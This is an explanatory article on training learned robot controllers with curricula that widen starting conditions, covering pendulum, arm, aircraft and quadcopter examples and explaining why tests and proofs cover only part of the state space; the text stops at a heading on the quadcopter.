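# Widening a learned controller's starting conditions, and verifying its behaviour beyond tested states

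## Starting states, training stages and what a test can show

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that takes the measured state of a machine and returns a control action, such as a motor torque. It is usually a neural network whose parameters are set by trial and error, mostly in simulation. Engineers often begin training from easy starting conditions and then widen them in stages, testing the controller before each widening. Researchers have applied parts of this procedure to robot arms, pendulums, quadcopters, aircraft and a satellite. One difficulty in all of these cases is that tests cover only a finite number of the infinitely many states from which the machine can start in service.

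### A pendulum with a weak motor

A pendulum that a motor must hold upright is small enough to show most of the problem. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular speed. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gives a version with a mass *m* of 0.15 kg, a length *l* of 0.5 m and a motor that can supply at most 0.7 newton metres. The motion follows

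$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - \mu\dot\theta + u, \qquad |u| \le 0.7$$

where the first term on the right is gravity pulling the pendulum over, the second is friction and *u* is the motor torque.

The motor's torque limit largely determines what the controller can do in this example. Gravity exerts its greatest torque, *mgl*, when the pendulum is horizontal. This is about 0.74 newton metres, slightly more than the motor can produce, so the motor can balance gravity only within about 72 degrees of upright. A pendulum released at rest at 80 degrees will fall, whatever the network computes. Getting it back up, if friction allows it at all, requires swinging it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that with limited torque the pendulum may have to move away from the target for a while to build up energy. The torque limit varies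 widely between papers. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, go as low as a third of *mgl*, which reduces the holding range to about 19 degrees. They note that earlier work on neural controllers allowed 8.15 times *mgl*, which is enough to lift the pendulum straight up from any position.

The pendulum and its controller form a closed loop, because the torque changes the state and the new state determines the next torque. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state until a time limit or a failure. At each step the simulator computes a reward, a number that scores that step, and training adjusts the network to raise the total reward.

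Each episode's starting state is drawn from a start-state distribution, for example "at rest, at an angle drawn evenly between −10 and 10 degrees". *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) treats this distribution as part of the task's definition, alongside the physics and the reward. Training raises the average total reward over this distribution, so a rare failure, such as a fall from one start in a thousand, barely lowers the score.

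The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to upright. Yang and colleagues define it as the largest invariant set with that property, where "invariant" means that the closed loop never leaves the set once inside. The region depends on both the controller and the pendulum, so retraining the network changes it, but no network can extend it to states from which the motor is too weak to recover. Whether a state lies in the region depends on velocity as well as angle. The motor can hold the pendulum at 60 degrees if it is at rest, but if it is moving outwards fast enough at that angle, it passes 72 degrees and falls.

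### Hard starts, easy starts and curricula

Suppose the reward is 1 when the pendulum reaches upright and 0 otherwise. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this kind of two-valued reward for robot tasks. An untrained network produces roughly random torques. If the motor is weak and the pendulum starts from hanging, these torques mostly cancel out, and the pendulum almost never gets near the top. According to *Region Growing Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the main difficulty with rare rewards is that random exploration is unlikely to finish the task from a start far from the goal.

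The failure persists because of how training updates are calculated. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic form of the policy-gradient method. Each update takes the parameter change that would make a chosen action more likely and multiplies it by an estimate of how much better than expected that action turned out. If every episode earns zero reward, no action turns out better than any other, so the update contains only noise and more episodes of the same kind do not help.

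One solution is to reward partial progress. Lee gives a swing-up cost that falls steadily as the pendulum rises, so even a poor episode provides some information. But such rewards take effort to design for each task, and every added term creates an incentive that may not match the goal. For instance, a reward for height discourages the backward swing that a weak motor needs.

Starting near the goal is simpler. If the pendulum starts at rest two degrees from upright, even a bad controller sometimes keeps it up for a moment, which gives training some success to learn from. Such starts are easy to set up in simulation, where a programmer can begin an episode in any state. *BaRC* (2018), a method for choosing them, assumes simulated training for that reason.

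A network returns a torque for every state, but training that stays near the goal does not correct the torques it returns in states far from its training data. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured the effect on simulated walking machines. They trained controllers from nearly identical starts, then tested them with each joint's starting angle drawn from a wider share of its range. A two-legged walker that scored 2,459 from its usual starts scored 61 when the starts covered 70 per cent of the joint range. A controller trained on those wider starts scored 1,256 on the same test.

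The loss did not occur on every machine. On one called HalfCheetah, the narrowly trained controller scored slightly higher from wide starts than the controller trained on them (2,118 against 2,002). Reda and colleagues observe that HalfCheetah is stable once it has fallen to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. They describe the four-legged Ant in the same way, but on Ant the narrowly trained controller scored only about half as much as the widely trained one. How well a controller copes with starts outside its training depends on the machine, and these results give no rule for predicting it.

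A curriculum is meant to avoid both failures. It is a sequence of training stages ordered from easy to hard, with fixed conditions within each stage. An advancement test is the criterion a controller must meet before the conditions widen. For the pendulum, one stage might use starts at rest within 10 degrees, and the next might extend them to 30 degrees once 95 of 100 test runs end upright. A person can write the stages, or a program can generate the starts.

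In practice, according to Narvekar and colleagues, practitioners typically end a training stage when performance stops improving or after a fixed number of episodes. Neither rule requires the controller to succeed. Performance can level off while the controller still drops the pendulum from a third of its starts, and the number of episodes doesn't measure success. Lee mentions success rates as a basis for advancing, and warns that training should keep some of the earlier cases because a controller can lose simple behaviour while it learns harder behaviour. Earlier tests need repeating for the same reason. Each round of training changes the controller's parameters, so after a pass at 10 degrees, only a new test at 10 degrees can show whether the retrained controller still works there.

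### What a designer can widen

So far, only the range of starting states has grown. A designer can also lengthen the task or vary the simulated machine's physical parameters, which is called domain randomisation. These changes place different demands on the controller.

Widening the starting states doesn't change the physics, but changing the mass does. With 50 grams more on the end of the pendulum, the same motor can hold it only within about 46 degrees of upright instead of 72, so some starts that were recoverable may no longer be, even for the best possible controller. Randomising over many masses may also make the controller act conservatively even on the nominal machine, as Lee notes of training across very different dynamics.

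Lengthening the task exposes slow faults. If the pendulum drifts by one degree per second, it passes a two-second test with a five-degree tolerance but fails a ten-second test with the same tolerance. A controller could pass the short test from a thousand starting states and still drift this way from every one of them.

Rajeswaran and colleagues built tasks in which a simulated walker sometimes begins lying on the ground and has to learn to get up. They also changed the reward, the termination rules and some masses and joint torques, so the tasks alone cannot isolate the effect of the wider starts. Their separate robustness experiment comes closer to isolating it, because it compares narrow and diverse starts with early termination switched off in both.

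### Starts, visited states, tested states and proved states

Suppose every training episode starts with the pendulum at rest within 10 degrees of upright. The network still receives data from many states other than these starting states, because the pendulum gains speed as it falls and again as the motor brings it back. In early episodes, when the controller is poor, the pendulum also falls through large angles. Much of the data from these other states comes from failures.

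The states a controller visits in training, more than the states it starts from, determine where it learns to perform well. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that controllers for the standard walking tasks worked only in the narrow region of states they tended to visit in training. Their walker moved well when it began upright and close to its normal gait, but a small push took it out of that region, and it fell and could not get up.

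The tested set is the finite list of starting states from which someone ran the finished controller. It might be a hundred dots on the chart, some inside the training line and some far outside it. The verified set is a continuous area for which someone has proved a property, such as convergence to upright, using a stated model of the pendulum. It may include states that no training or test run entered, and a successful test may start outside it.

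A successful test covers slightly more than the starting state tested. If the controller is fixed and deterministic, and the recorded state is complete, then what happens next depends only on the present state. The controller therefore also succeeds from every later state along a run that converges to upright. This extends the hundred tested points to a hundred curves, which still cover no area. The same reasoning does not apply to states visited in training, when the parameters were different and the torques usually included deliberate random variation.

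Proofs err in the other direction, by leaving out states that are safe. Yang and colleagues proved convergence for part of the state space using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path inside the proved region. With a torque limit of 1.36 times *mgl*, their simulations also converged from many starts outside that region. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) reports the same for its pendulum, even for starts outside the box of states that the proof search covered. The controller may therefore still work from a state outside the verified set, but successful simulations there show only that it converged from the starts tested.

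The 2021 work also shows why it matters that a proof applies only to the stated model. The researchers built the controller and the Lyapunov function using a neural network that approximated the pendulum's motion. The controller worked in simulation on the original equations too, but the proof did not cover those equations because the network only approximated them. A real pendulum would add further errors.

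### What angle and speed leave out

The discussion so far assumes that angle and speed fully describe the pendulum's state. Lee has students explain why position alone is not enough for a robot (the same position at a different speed leads to a different future) and lists actuator temperature, battery charge and the previous control action as other possible parts of the state. For example, a motor still delivering torque from its last command will move the pendulum differently from a motor at rest, even if the angle and speed are identical. A test log that records only angle and speed cannot distinguish these two starting states.

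Delay has a similar effect. In Lee's figures, a controller that updates 10 to 50 times a second has 20 to 100 milliseconds between updates, and sensing and communication add more delay. A pendulum moving at 2 radians per second covers about 11 degrees in 100 milliseconds, so by the time the torque is applied, the pendulum has left the state the torque was computed for. Many simulators pause the physics while the network computes, so neither training nor tests in the same simulator include the computation delay.

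Imperfect sensing also adds variables to the starting state. In one of Yang and colleagues' pendulum examples, the controller measures only the angle and estimates the rest. Their proof has to cover four variables: the true angle and speed, and the error in the estimate of each. A test that always begins with a correct estimate covers only the small part of that space where both errors are zero.

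### Why nobody can test every start

The obvious remedy is to choose some values for each variable and run the controller from every combination. With *M* values for each of *n* variables, this grid has *Mⁿ* points. Lee discusses this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality. A quadcopter has twelve variables, counting position, orientation and the rates of change of both. At ten values per variable and one millisecond per run, the totals are as follows.

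| Variables in the starting state | Number of starts | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 (pendulum with estimation errors) | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 12 (quadcopter) | a million million | about 32 years |
| 16 (quadcopter with four motor speeds) | ten thousand million million | about 317,000 years |

The pendulum grid's ten values are also coarse. Spread around a full circle, they are 36 degrees apart, so the grid could locate the edge of the region of attraction only to within 36 degrees. A finer grid would still leave gaps. In a smooth system, a successful run implies that starts close enough to the tested one also succeed, but it does not show how close they must be.

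Random sampling avoids the grid's growth but supports a weaker conclusion. It estimates how often the controller fails under a chosen distribution, with a confidence that depends on the number of runs. A proof covers whole regions, but it also takes longer to compute as variables are added. The verifier that Yang and colleagues used took 33 seconds for a two-variable pendulum and 8.9 hours for a simplified quadcopter with eight variables.

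### Margins

A pass alone does not show how close the controller came to failing. A margin is the measured or proved distance between the controller's behaviour and a failure or limit. If the pendulum never leans more than 50 degrees in testing and the motor can hold it up to 72, the angle margin is 22 degrees. If the motor can produce 0.7 newton metres and never uses more than 0.5, the torque margin is 0.2 newton metres. The time margin is the extra delay the control loop can tolerate before the pendulum falls. Aircraft, satellites and robot arms need different kinds of margin, and one kind cannot be converted into another, since a controller can have plenty of spare torque and almost no tolerance for delay.

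A margin also applies only under the conditions used to work it out. The 22-degree margin above is for a mass of 0.15 kg. With the extra 50 grams, the holding limit drops to 46 degrees, so a pendulum that leans to 50 degrees exceeds it.

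## Robot assembly learned backwards from the goal

Starting a learning robot near its goal is an old idea. *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asada, Noda and colleagues, 1996) describes teaching a wheeled robot with one camera to shoot a ball into a goal. When the robot could start anywhere, it made no progress in a week of computing, so the researchers started it close to the goal and moved it farther away in stages. They called this learning from easy missions. Other engineers built sequences of controllers backwards from a goal, so that each controller brought the machine to a state from which the next could take over, but they needed a model of how the machine moves.

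Asada and colleagues estimated the reduction in trials for an idealised line of *k* states with the goal at one end and *m* possible actions in each state. A learner that always starts at the far end needs up to *mᵏ + mᵏ⁻¹ + … + m* trials, because each arrival at the goal corrects the learned value of only one more state. A learner that starts one state from the goal, then two, and so on needs at most *m × k*. With three actions and ten states, the maximum falls from 88,572 trials to 30. The estimate assumes that someone already knows the exact order of the states, and Asada and colleagues concede that such a person would not need learning.

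For the real robot, it was enough to order the starts roughly by the goal's apparent size in the camera image, since the goal looks larger from nearby. Training moved to a harder set once the learned values for the current set had almost stopped changing, a rule that does not require the robot to score.

The starting positions for an arm fitting a ring over a peg can't be ordered so simply. A ring lying beside the base of the peg is a few centimetres from its goal, but the arm has to lift it over the top and lower it into place. Florensa and four colleagues dealt with this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* by having a program find the starting positions.

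### The algorithm

1. Begin a list of starts with a single state, the goal itself. For the ring task, this is the ring at the bottom of the peg.
2. From a state on the list, apply random actions for 50 time steps and record every state along the way. Repeat this from any state recorded so far until there are 10,000, then draw 200 of them.
3. Add 100 starts from a store of earlier ones, so that the controller doesn't forget them.
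4. Train the controller on episodes that begin from these 300 starts.
5. For each start, work out what share of its training episodes reached the goal. Keep the starts between 10 and 90 per cent and copy them into the store.
6. Go back to step 2 and walk outwards from the starts just kept.

Florensa (2017), in *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents*, calls the starts kept in step 5 "starts of intermediate difficulty" and explains why training from the others is a waste of effort. The policy-gradient update weights each episode by *R − p*, where *R* is 1 if the episode reached the goal and 0 if it did not, and *p* is the controller's current probability of success from that start. This weight is zero when the controller always succeeds or always fails from a start, so those starts contribute nothing to the update. The mean square of the weight is *p*(1 − *p*), which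 is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.09 at the bounds of 10 and 90 per cent, and less than 0.01 at 1 per cent.

The filter runs again in every round because, as Florensa notes, a start can leave the useful range when the controller masters it or when an update makes the controller worse at it.

Step 2 randomises the actions and uses the simulator to compute where the arm ends up, so every resulting state is one the simulated arm can reach by moving. Adding small random numbers to the joint angles would be simpler, but could produce physically impossible starting states. On a metre-long arm, a one-degree change at the shoulder moves the hand by about 1.7 centimetres, which is enough to put a tight-fitting ring inside the solid peg.

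The random walks also give a better measure of distance. Few walks that start with the ring at the bottom of the peg would move it up, over the top and down to the table beside the peg. The ring's position on the table therefore tends to join the list late, after the controller has learned to succeed from many of the states in between.

### Two rounds with invented numbers

The table shows two rounds of the ring task. It describes each start only by the ring's height on the peg, although a real start is a full set of joint angles. The success rates are invented.

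| Round | Ring height | Origin of the start | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | walk from the goal | 95% | dropped, too easy |
| 1 | 6 cm | walk from the goal | 60% | kept and stored |
| 1 | 9 cm | walk from the goal | 20% | kept and stored |
| 1 | 13 cm | walk from the goal | 0% | dropped, too hard |
| 2 | 8 cm | walk from 6 cm | 85% | kept and stored |
| 2 | 12 cm | walk from 9 cm | 40% | kept and stored |
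| 2 | 16 cm | walk from 9 cm | 5% | dropped, too hard |
| 2 | 6 cm | store | 92% | dropped, stays in the store |

The peg is 15 centimetres tall, so by the second round a walk has lifted the ring clear of it. The controller can't yet get the ring back on from there, so the program drops that start. A walk from 12 centimetres may reach a similar start in round 3, when the controller is better. The 13-centimetre start from round 1 can come back in the same way.

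The start at 4 centimetres never entered the store because it was too easy the first time the program measured it. Episodes from higher up still pass through similar states on the way down. But if later training made the controller worse at exactly that state, the state would return to the list only if a random walk happened to reach it.

### The experiments

Florensa's team tried the method on four simulated tasks. In two, a point mass and a four-legged robot had to reach the end of a maze. In the third, an arm with seven joints had to bring the ring within 3 centimetres of the bottom of the peg, from any feasible position with the ring up to 40 centimetres away. In the fourth, the same arm had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it further in and turn it back. The controller received a reward only for completing the task.

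The main baseline used the same learning algorithm but drew its starts evenly from the whole target range from the beginning. It reached the goal from about 10 per cent of the ring starts and 2 per cent of the key starts. Even these low figures overstate its ability. The ring was already on the peg in 5,660 of the 39,530 ring test states (about 14 per cent), and the key was somewhere inside the lock in about 22 per cent of the key test states. The baseline had learned only to complete nearly finished tasks, whereas with the curriculum the arm succeeded from many starts well away from the peg and the lock.

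In the maze, some baseline runs extrapolated badly and learned to reach the goal from one side only. Their first few successes had all started on that side, and the updates then trained the controller to move in the same direction everywhere, even where that led away from the goal.

To find out how much the filter in step 5 contributed, the team removed it and let the random walks begin from every start in the previous round. The controller learned more slowly than with the filter, though still better than the baseline. The point-mass maze was small enough for the researchers to also sample states from the whole maze, measure the controller's success from each, and train only on those with success rates between the bounds. The controller then learned faster and achieved a better final result, so random walks are an imperfect substitute for this thorough search. However, the search needed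 orders of magnitude more simulation, which rules it out for the arm.

They also tried having a second network propose the starts. This proposer received a reward when the learner took longer to return to the goal than the proposer had taken to leave it. The method did badly in the point-mass maze, where the learner never reached the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starts. Once the learner could return quickly from the proposed starts, the proposer received no reward and so had no signal to guide its next proposals.

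The test set provides limited support for claims about untried states. The team couldn't sample the target range evenly because most random combinations of joint angles put some part of the arm inside another object. Instead, they built the test set from long random walks that began at the goal, the same procedure that generates the training starts. States that such walks seldom reach are therefore scarce in both training and testing. Every episode also began with the arm at rest, so the experiments included no start with the arm already swinging towards the peg.

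### Three assumptions and a stalled aircraft

The method assumes that the simulator can begin an episode in any state, that the designer supplies one state at the goal, and that random actions have some chance of leading from the goal to every start and from every start back to the goal. Assembly mostly satisfies the third assumption, since an arm that can push a ring down a peg can usually pull it up again.

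An aeroplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose to regain speed, which makes the aeroplane lose height. Suppose the goal is steady level flight at 500 metres and recovery uses at least 100 metres of height.

The first assumption holds only in a simulator whose state is complete. The airflow over a stalled wing depends on how the wing got there, so two stalls with the same speed and attitude can develop differently. A goal state is easy to name, but the aeroplane is moving in it, so setting all initial velocities to zero, as Florensa's team did for the arm, would make no sense.

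The third assumption fails in both directions. Random control movements from level flight can lead to a stall at 80 metres, from which no controller can recover. The filter rejects such a start because its success rate is zero, but only after some wasted episodes. A worse problem is a recoverable state that the random walks never find. A steep climb at very low speed may leave plenty of height for recovery, but getting into it takes a sustained pull on the controls, and random actions tend to cancel out. The controller would then never train from that state, and the gap wouldn't show in the training record, which lists only the starts that the program found.

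### Working backwards with a model

*BaRC* makes a related objection to random walks. On an unstable machine, a few random actions from a useful start can lead to a state too different to be useful. If the machine's motion forwards in time differs greatly from its motion backwards, the walks may never reach the states it will actually start from.

The remedy in *BaRC* is to compute the starts from an approximate model of the machine. For a target set *F* and a short time *T*, the backward reachable set is

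$$\mathcal{R}(T;F) = \{\,s : \text{some control takes the model from } s \text{ into } F \text{ after time } T\,\}$$

The backward reachable set contains every state from which some sequence of actions leads to the goal, however unlikely random actions would be to produce that sequence, whereas a random walk finds only the states that random actions happen to reach from the goal. For the aeroplane, an exact calculation would leave out the stall at 80 metres and eventually include the slow, steep climb, as long as the model described stalled flight correctly.

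Training starts from states from which, according to the model, the goal can be reached within 0.1 seconds. The program mixes 200 of these with 100 earlier starts, trains the controller and records the starts from which it succeeds more than half the time. It repeats this until the controller succeeds from more than half the starts in the stage, then computes the next set backwards. The method of Florensa's team instead takes new walks in every round, regardless of the results.

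The researchers compared the two curricula on a simulated car with five state variables and on a quadcopter confined to a vertical plane. The car had to reach a point at a given speed and heading from 100 starting positions behind it. With the model-based curriculum, its success rate passed 95 per cent in fewer than thirty rounds in all five runs, while with the random-walk curriculum it stalled between 20 and 40 per cent. The quadcopter had to fly past obstacles to a far corner. Without a curriculum, it learned to hover in place, which avoided collisions but never reached the goal. Rewarding it for getting closer only made it hover slightly nearer. The random walks soon became unstable and seldom led to any reward. With the model-based curriculum, the quadcopter learned to reach the goal within four to eight rounds.

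These results provide limited evidence about approximate models, because in the main experiments the curriculum used the same equations of motion as the simulator. The researchers tested deliberate errors only on the car, adding speed disturbances, biased controls and steering that turned 1.5 times as sharply as commanded. The model-based curriculum still did best in all three cases. An aeroplane model that is wrong about stalled flight could contain larger errors than these, and those errors could change which states are recoverable.

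The backward reachable sets were also approximate because the exact calculation becomes intractable beyond about five variables, so the program splits the machine into parts with one or two variables each. The resulting sets include some states from which even the model couldn't reach the target. This does little harm when choosing training starts, because the controller fails from those states and the program doesn't use them to generate further starts. But a safety claim based on these sets could wrongly cover states from which the target can't be reached. Even an exact set would show only that some control works from each state, not that the trained network applies it. Methods that widen a proved region, which a later section describes, have to analyse the network itself.

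Expert demonstrations also get around the irreversibility problem. In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) trained a grid-world agent to follow written instructions, such as fetching an object from behind a locked door. Random walks that began beside the goal kept returning to it, so the researchers instead started the agent one step before the end of each of 1,000 expert demonstrations, then two steps, and so on. Each starting point lies on a route that an expert has already followed to the goal, so the route need not work in reverse.

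The agent moved back a stage once it succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. In a second version the threshold rose from 70 to 99 per cent over the stages. The curriculum solved three door-unlocking tasks that the same algorithm could not solve without it. It didn't help on the simplest tasks, and on large maps with long demonstrations it was slower or failed. Demonstrations also restrict training to states near the routes that experts took, so they rarely show how to recover from mistakes that an expert pilot doesn't make.

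### How fast to widen

Random walks with large actions produce starts that are too hard, while small actions produce starts that the controller has already mastered. The best size depends on the task. In *Region Growing Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, a two-jointed arm learned well with a random-action size *σ* of 0.1 and not at all with a large one. A task in which the controller pushed a cube through a maze needed a *σ* close to 1 and went very badly below 0.25. The researchers therefore let the success rate set the size:

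$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + 2\,(\bar r - 0.7)$$

Here *r̄* is the controller's average success in the current round. The program limits each change to 0.5 and keeps *σ* between 0.1 and 1. At 80 per cent success, *σ* grows by 0.2, so the next starts lie further out, and at 50 per cent it shrinks by 0.4. With the same settings on both tasks, this rule did about as well as the best fixed *σ* for each.

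Region growing also widens the goals. The controller receives the goal as an input and has to learn to move between any two states in the region. The program keeps starts with a success rate between 30 and 90 per cent, but it records success for each start, not for each pair of start and goal. A start from which the controller always reaches nearby goals but never a distant one can therefore have a success rate of 70 per cent and be kept. In the cube maze, the choice of the first state could double the final success rate, because from some first states the controller did not have to learn to use the narrow corridor.

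In *Training Efficient Controllers via Analytic Policy Gradient*, Wiedemann, Wüest and colleagues (2022) gradually increased how far a simulated drone could stray from a reference path. Whenever the drone went beyond the current limit, the simulator put it back on the path. For a quadcopter, the limit began at 0.1 metres and rose by 0.05 metres every five epochs (rounds of training), up to 2 metres. For a fixed-wing drone, it began at 4 metres and rose by 0.5 metres every epoch towards 20 metres.

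The method calculates updates directly from the simulator's equations and gets information from every time step, so rare rewards were not the problem here. Instead, large deviations from the path made early training unstable. The quadcopter's tracking error fell steadily with the curriculum but fluctuated without it, showing no significant improvement.

The limit on distance from the path rises on a timetable, whether or not the quadcopter has learned to cope with the current limit. Training begins at half speed, however, and the speed rises only after the quadcopter has followed whole paths without reaching the distance limit, which then drops back to 0.1 metres. The final tests counted a flight as failed only beyond 5 metres from the path, but the training data stopped at 2 metres, so a recovery from 3 metres would be extrapolation. Practice at larger distances also did not prepare the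 controller for different physics. When Wiedemann and colleagues added air drag that was absent from training, the average error rose from 0.05 to 0.56 metres. It fell to 0.07 metres after further training with 1,000 samples of the new motion.

### Why the success bounds are not a safety test

Reverse curriculum generation drops a start when the controller succeeds there more than 90 per cent of the time. It calculates that rate from the training episodes themselves, not from a separate test, although dropping the start seems to imply one. The difference matters because Lee's 2026 text still mentions success rates as a basis for widening.

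According to Florensa, most starts get at least three episodes in a round. With exactly three, the measured success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so the bounds of 10 and 90 per cent simply keep any start with at least one success and one failure. If the controller's true success rate from a start is 50 per cent, all three episodes will succeed one time in eight, and the program will drop the start as mastered. At a true rate of 80 per cent, this happens about half the time. Such mistakes do little harm to training, since a nearby start will probably turn up in a later round.

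The episodes don't measure a single controller either, because Florensa's team updated the network five times per round. The team acknowledged that running separate episodes from each start would be the proper way to estimate success, but decided against it because of the extra simulation. Reusing the training episodes was accurate enough for choosing training data, the team's only use for the estimates.

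The program also drops a start from the next round when the controller almost never succeeds from it, because the controller can't learn anything from it yet. If the controller never improves there, the start stays off the list. A test would instead report that failure, which would be the most important result of the round for someone deciding whether the robot may begin from that state in service.

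The gates that hold back a whole stage are closer to an advancement test, but they are lenient. The gate in *BaRC* opens when the controller succeeds from just over half the starts. Srinivasan and colleagues used a threshold of 90 per cent, which still lets through a controller that fails one time in ten. An adequate test would freeze the controller, draw new starts from a stated distribution and fix the number of runs in advance, as the statistical methods for testing between stages do.

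## How a pendulum and a quadcopter behave from untrained starts

A training score measures only how well a controller does from the starts used in training. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied how that training affects the controller's behaviour from other starts. They derived the effect exactly for some linear systems, the simplest kind in control theory, then ran experiments on a simulated pendulum and quadcopter.

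### Controllers that agree on the trained starts

In a linear system, the state *x* is a list of *D* numbers, and each new state is a fixed combination of the previous state and the control action *u*:

$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}$$

The matrix *A* describes how the machine moves on its own, and *B* describes how the control action *u* changes that motion. The controller is a matrix *K* that sets *u* = *Kx*, where *x* is the state, so each step multiplies the state by *A* + *BK*. The aim is to bring every number in the state to zero. The cost of an episode is the squared length of the state, summed from the start to step *H*, the horizon.

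The standard form of this problem, the linear quadratic regulator, also penalizes control effort. Razin and colleagues drop that penalty and assume that the actuators can push the state in any direction. The best controller then drives the state to zero in one step, so the only cost left is that of the initial state, and any cost above that is excess cost.

Training begins with *K* = 0, a controller that does nothing. Each update calculates how the cost would change with each entry of *K*, then moves *K* a little in the direction that lowers the cost. This is policy gradient, except that it calculates the slopes from the equations of motion instead of estimating them from noisy trial episodes.

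A controller is perfect from a trained start *x*₀ exactly when (*A* + *BK*)*x*₀ = 0. If the trained starts don't span all *D* directions, infinitely many controllers meet this condition for every trained start. The training problem is then underdetermined, since these controllers all have the same training cost but may behave very differently from untrained starts.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let *A* and *B* both be the identity matrix, so that a state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. Training uses one start, *e*₁ = (1, 0). A perfect score from *e*₁ fixes the first column of *K* but not the second, which determines what happens from *e*₂ = (0, 1). Here are three of the possible controllers, with a horizon of 5.

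| Control applied at *e*₂ | What happens from *e*₂ | Excess cost from *e*₁ | Excess cost from *e*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −*e*₂ | the state is zero after one step | 0 | 0 |
| none | the state never changes | 0 | 5 |
| +*e*₂ | the state doubles at every step | 0 | 1,364 |

Policy gradient finds the second of these controllers. Every state in an episode that starts from *e*₁ is a multiple of *e*₁, so the second column of *K* never affects the training cost. The gradient with respect to that column is zero at every update, so the column keeps its initial value of zero. As a result, a state that starts at *e*₂ never decays. It adds a cost of 1 at each of the *H* steps after the start, so the excess cost equals the horizon *H* however long training continues.

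Training from more starts along the same line would not help. The learned controller already cancels (100, 0), which is a hundred times as far from the target as its training start, but it does nothing at (0, 0.01), which is almost at the target.

### The directions visited in training

The first proposition in Razin and colleagues' paper extends this result to other linear systems. If a state is at right angles to every state visited during training, the learned controller applies zero control there. This is because, as in the example, each row of an update is a combination of visited states, so no update can change the control in a direction at right angles to all of them. The control there is zero only because *K* began at zero. A controller with a different initial *K* would keep its initial behaviour in those directions.

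The harm this does depends on the machine. If *A* halved the state at every step, *e*₂ would mostly decay on its own, and the excess cost over five steps would be 0.33. If *A* enlarged the state by 10 per cent at every step, the excess cost over five steps would be 9.2, and it would keep rising with further steps.

The proposition concerns the states visited, which can cover many more directions than the starting states. In Razin and colleagues' second example, without control input, the state moves from direction *e*₁ to *e*₂, then *e*₃ and so on up to *e*_D, then back to *e*₁. An untrained controller does nothing, so the first episode from *e*₁ passes through every direction.

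To measure the benefit, they compare the learned controller with a baseline that cancels *e*₁ and applies no control at right angles to it. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation. Their second proposition says that, when *H* is a multiple of *D* and the learning rate has a particular value,

$$\frac{\text{excess cost of the learned controller}}{\text{excess cost of the baseline}} \le \frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

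where both costs are averages over the untrained directions. For *D* = 5, the bound is 0.64 at a horizon of 5 and 0.0256 at a horizon of 45. The same bound applies to a second measure, the squared length of what remains after a single step. For that measure an exact formula in the paper gives lower values, 0.30 and 0.012.

The correction is uneven. At *D* = *H* = 5, one step under the learned controller leaves 20 per cent of *e*₂, 40 per cent of *e*₃, 60 per cent of *e*₄ and 80 per cent of *e*₅. The state visits *e*₁ first and *e*₅ last, so cancelling it at *e*₁ removes the cost of all five later steps, while cancelling it at *e*₅ removes only that of the last. The slope for *e*₅, and therefore the correction, is a fifth as large as for *e*₁. A longer horizon evens out the correction because the state goes round the cycle many times.

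Changing the cost can also even out the benefit of cancelling the state in different directions. If only the first of the state's five numbers counts towards the cost, cancelling the state in any direction reduces the cost by the same amount. The learned controller then cancels the state completely in all five directions, even at a horizon of 5.

The figure for a horizon of 45 is theoretical. In the team's experiments with five dimensions, training became unreliable when the horizon was much longer than 8.

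The shift system is unusually well suited to its trained start. The paper's main theorem covers less convenient systems, in which every entry of *A* is drawn at random from a normal distribution. From any start, almost every such system, run without control for *D* steps, passes through enough states to span all *D* directions. According to the theorem, a single update then gives some extrapolation, on average over the random systems and with high probability when *D* is large enough.

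Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the first update, the one-step measure and Gaussian matrices, and that it requires a learning rate that shrinks extremely fast as the horizon grows. For *D* = *H* = 5, the largest permitted learning rate is about 1 in 260 billion, and the guaranteed improvement is about 15 parts in a trillion. The theorem therefore proves that some extrapolation occurs, but not that the amount is useful.

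Experiments with full training gave much larger improvements. Over 20 runs in five dimensions, the typical controller extrapolated substantially on the shift system and random systems, but not at all on the identity system. Controllers often extrapolated less on random systems than on the shift system, and the theory doesn't explain why.

### The pendulum

For the pendulum, Razin and colleagues replaced the matrix *K* with a small neural network and trained it from only two starts, at rest about 29 degrees to either side of upright. They then ran it for five simulated seconds from each of five untrained starts, also at rest. One was hanging straight down, two were 135 degrees from upright and two were horizontal. All five runs ended within about 2.5 degrees of upright and almost motionless.

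Their explanation is that an untrained network produces almost no torque, so in early training episodes the pendulum falls and passes through the lower angles. This is close to the linear theory but not identical. The simulated pendulum has no friction, and when it falls freely from 29 degrees it passes the hanging position at about 6 radians per second, whereas the test started it there at rest. Early training had therefore covered that angle but not at zero speed, and the network still produced suitable torques.

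The motor was also much stronger than the weak motors described earlier. The equations set no torque limit, so the controller could lift the pendulum straight up from hanging without having to learn to swing it up.

*Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) describes an earlier pendulum experiment that trained controllers from a single start and scored them across the whole range of states. The neural-network controllers could perform much worse even when the start changed only slightly.

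### The quadcopter

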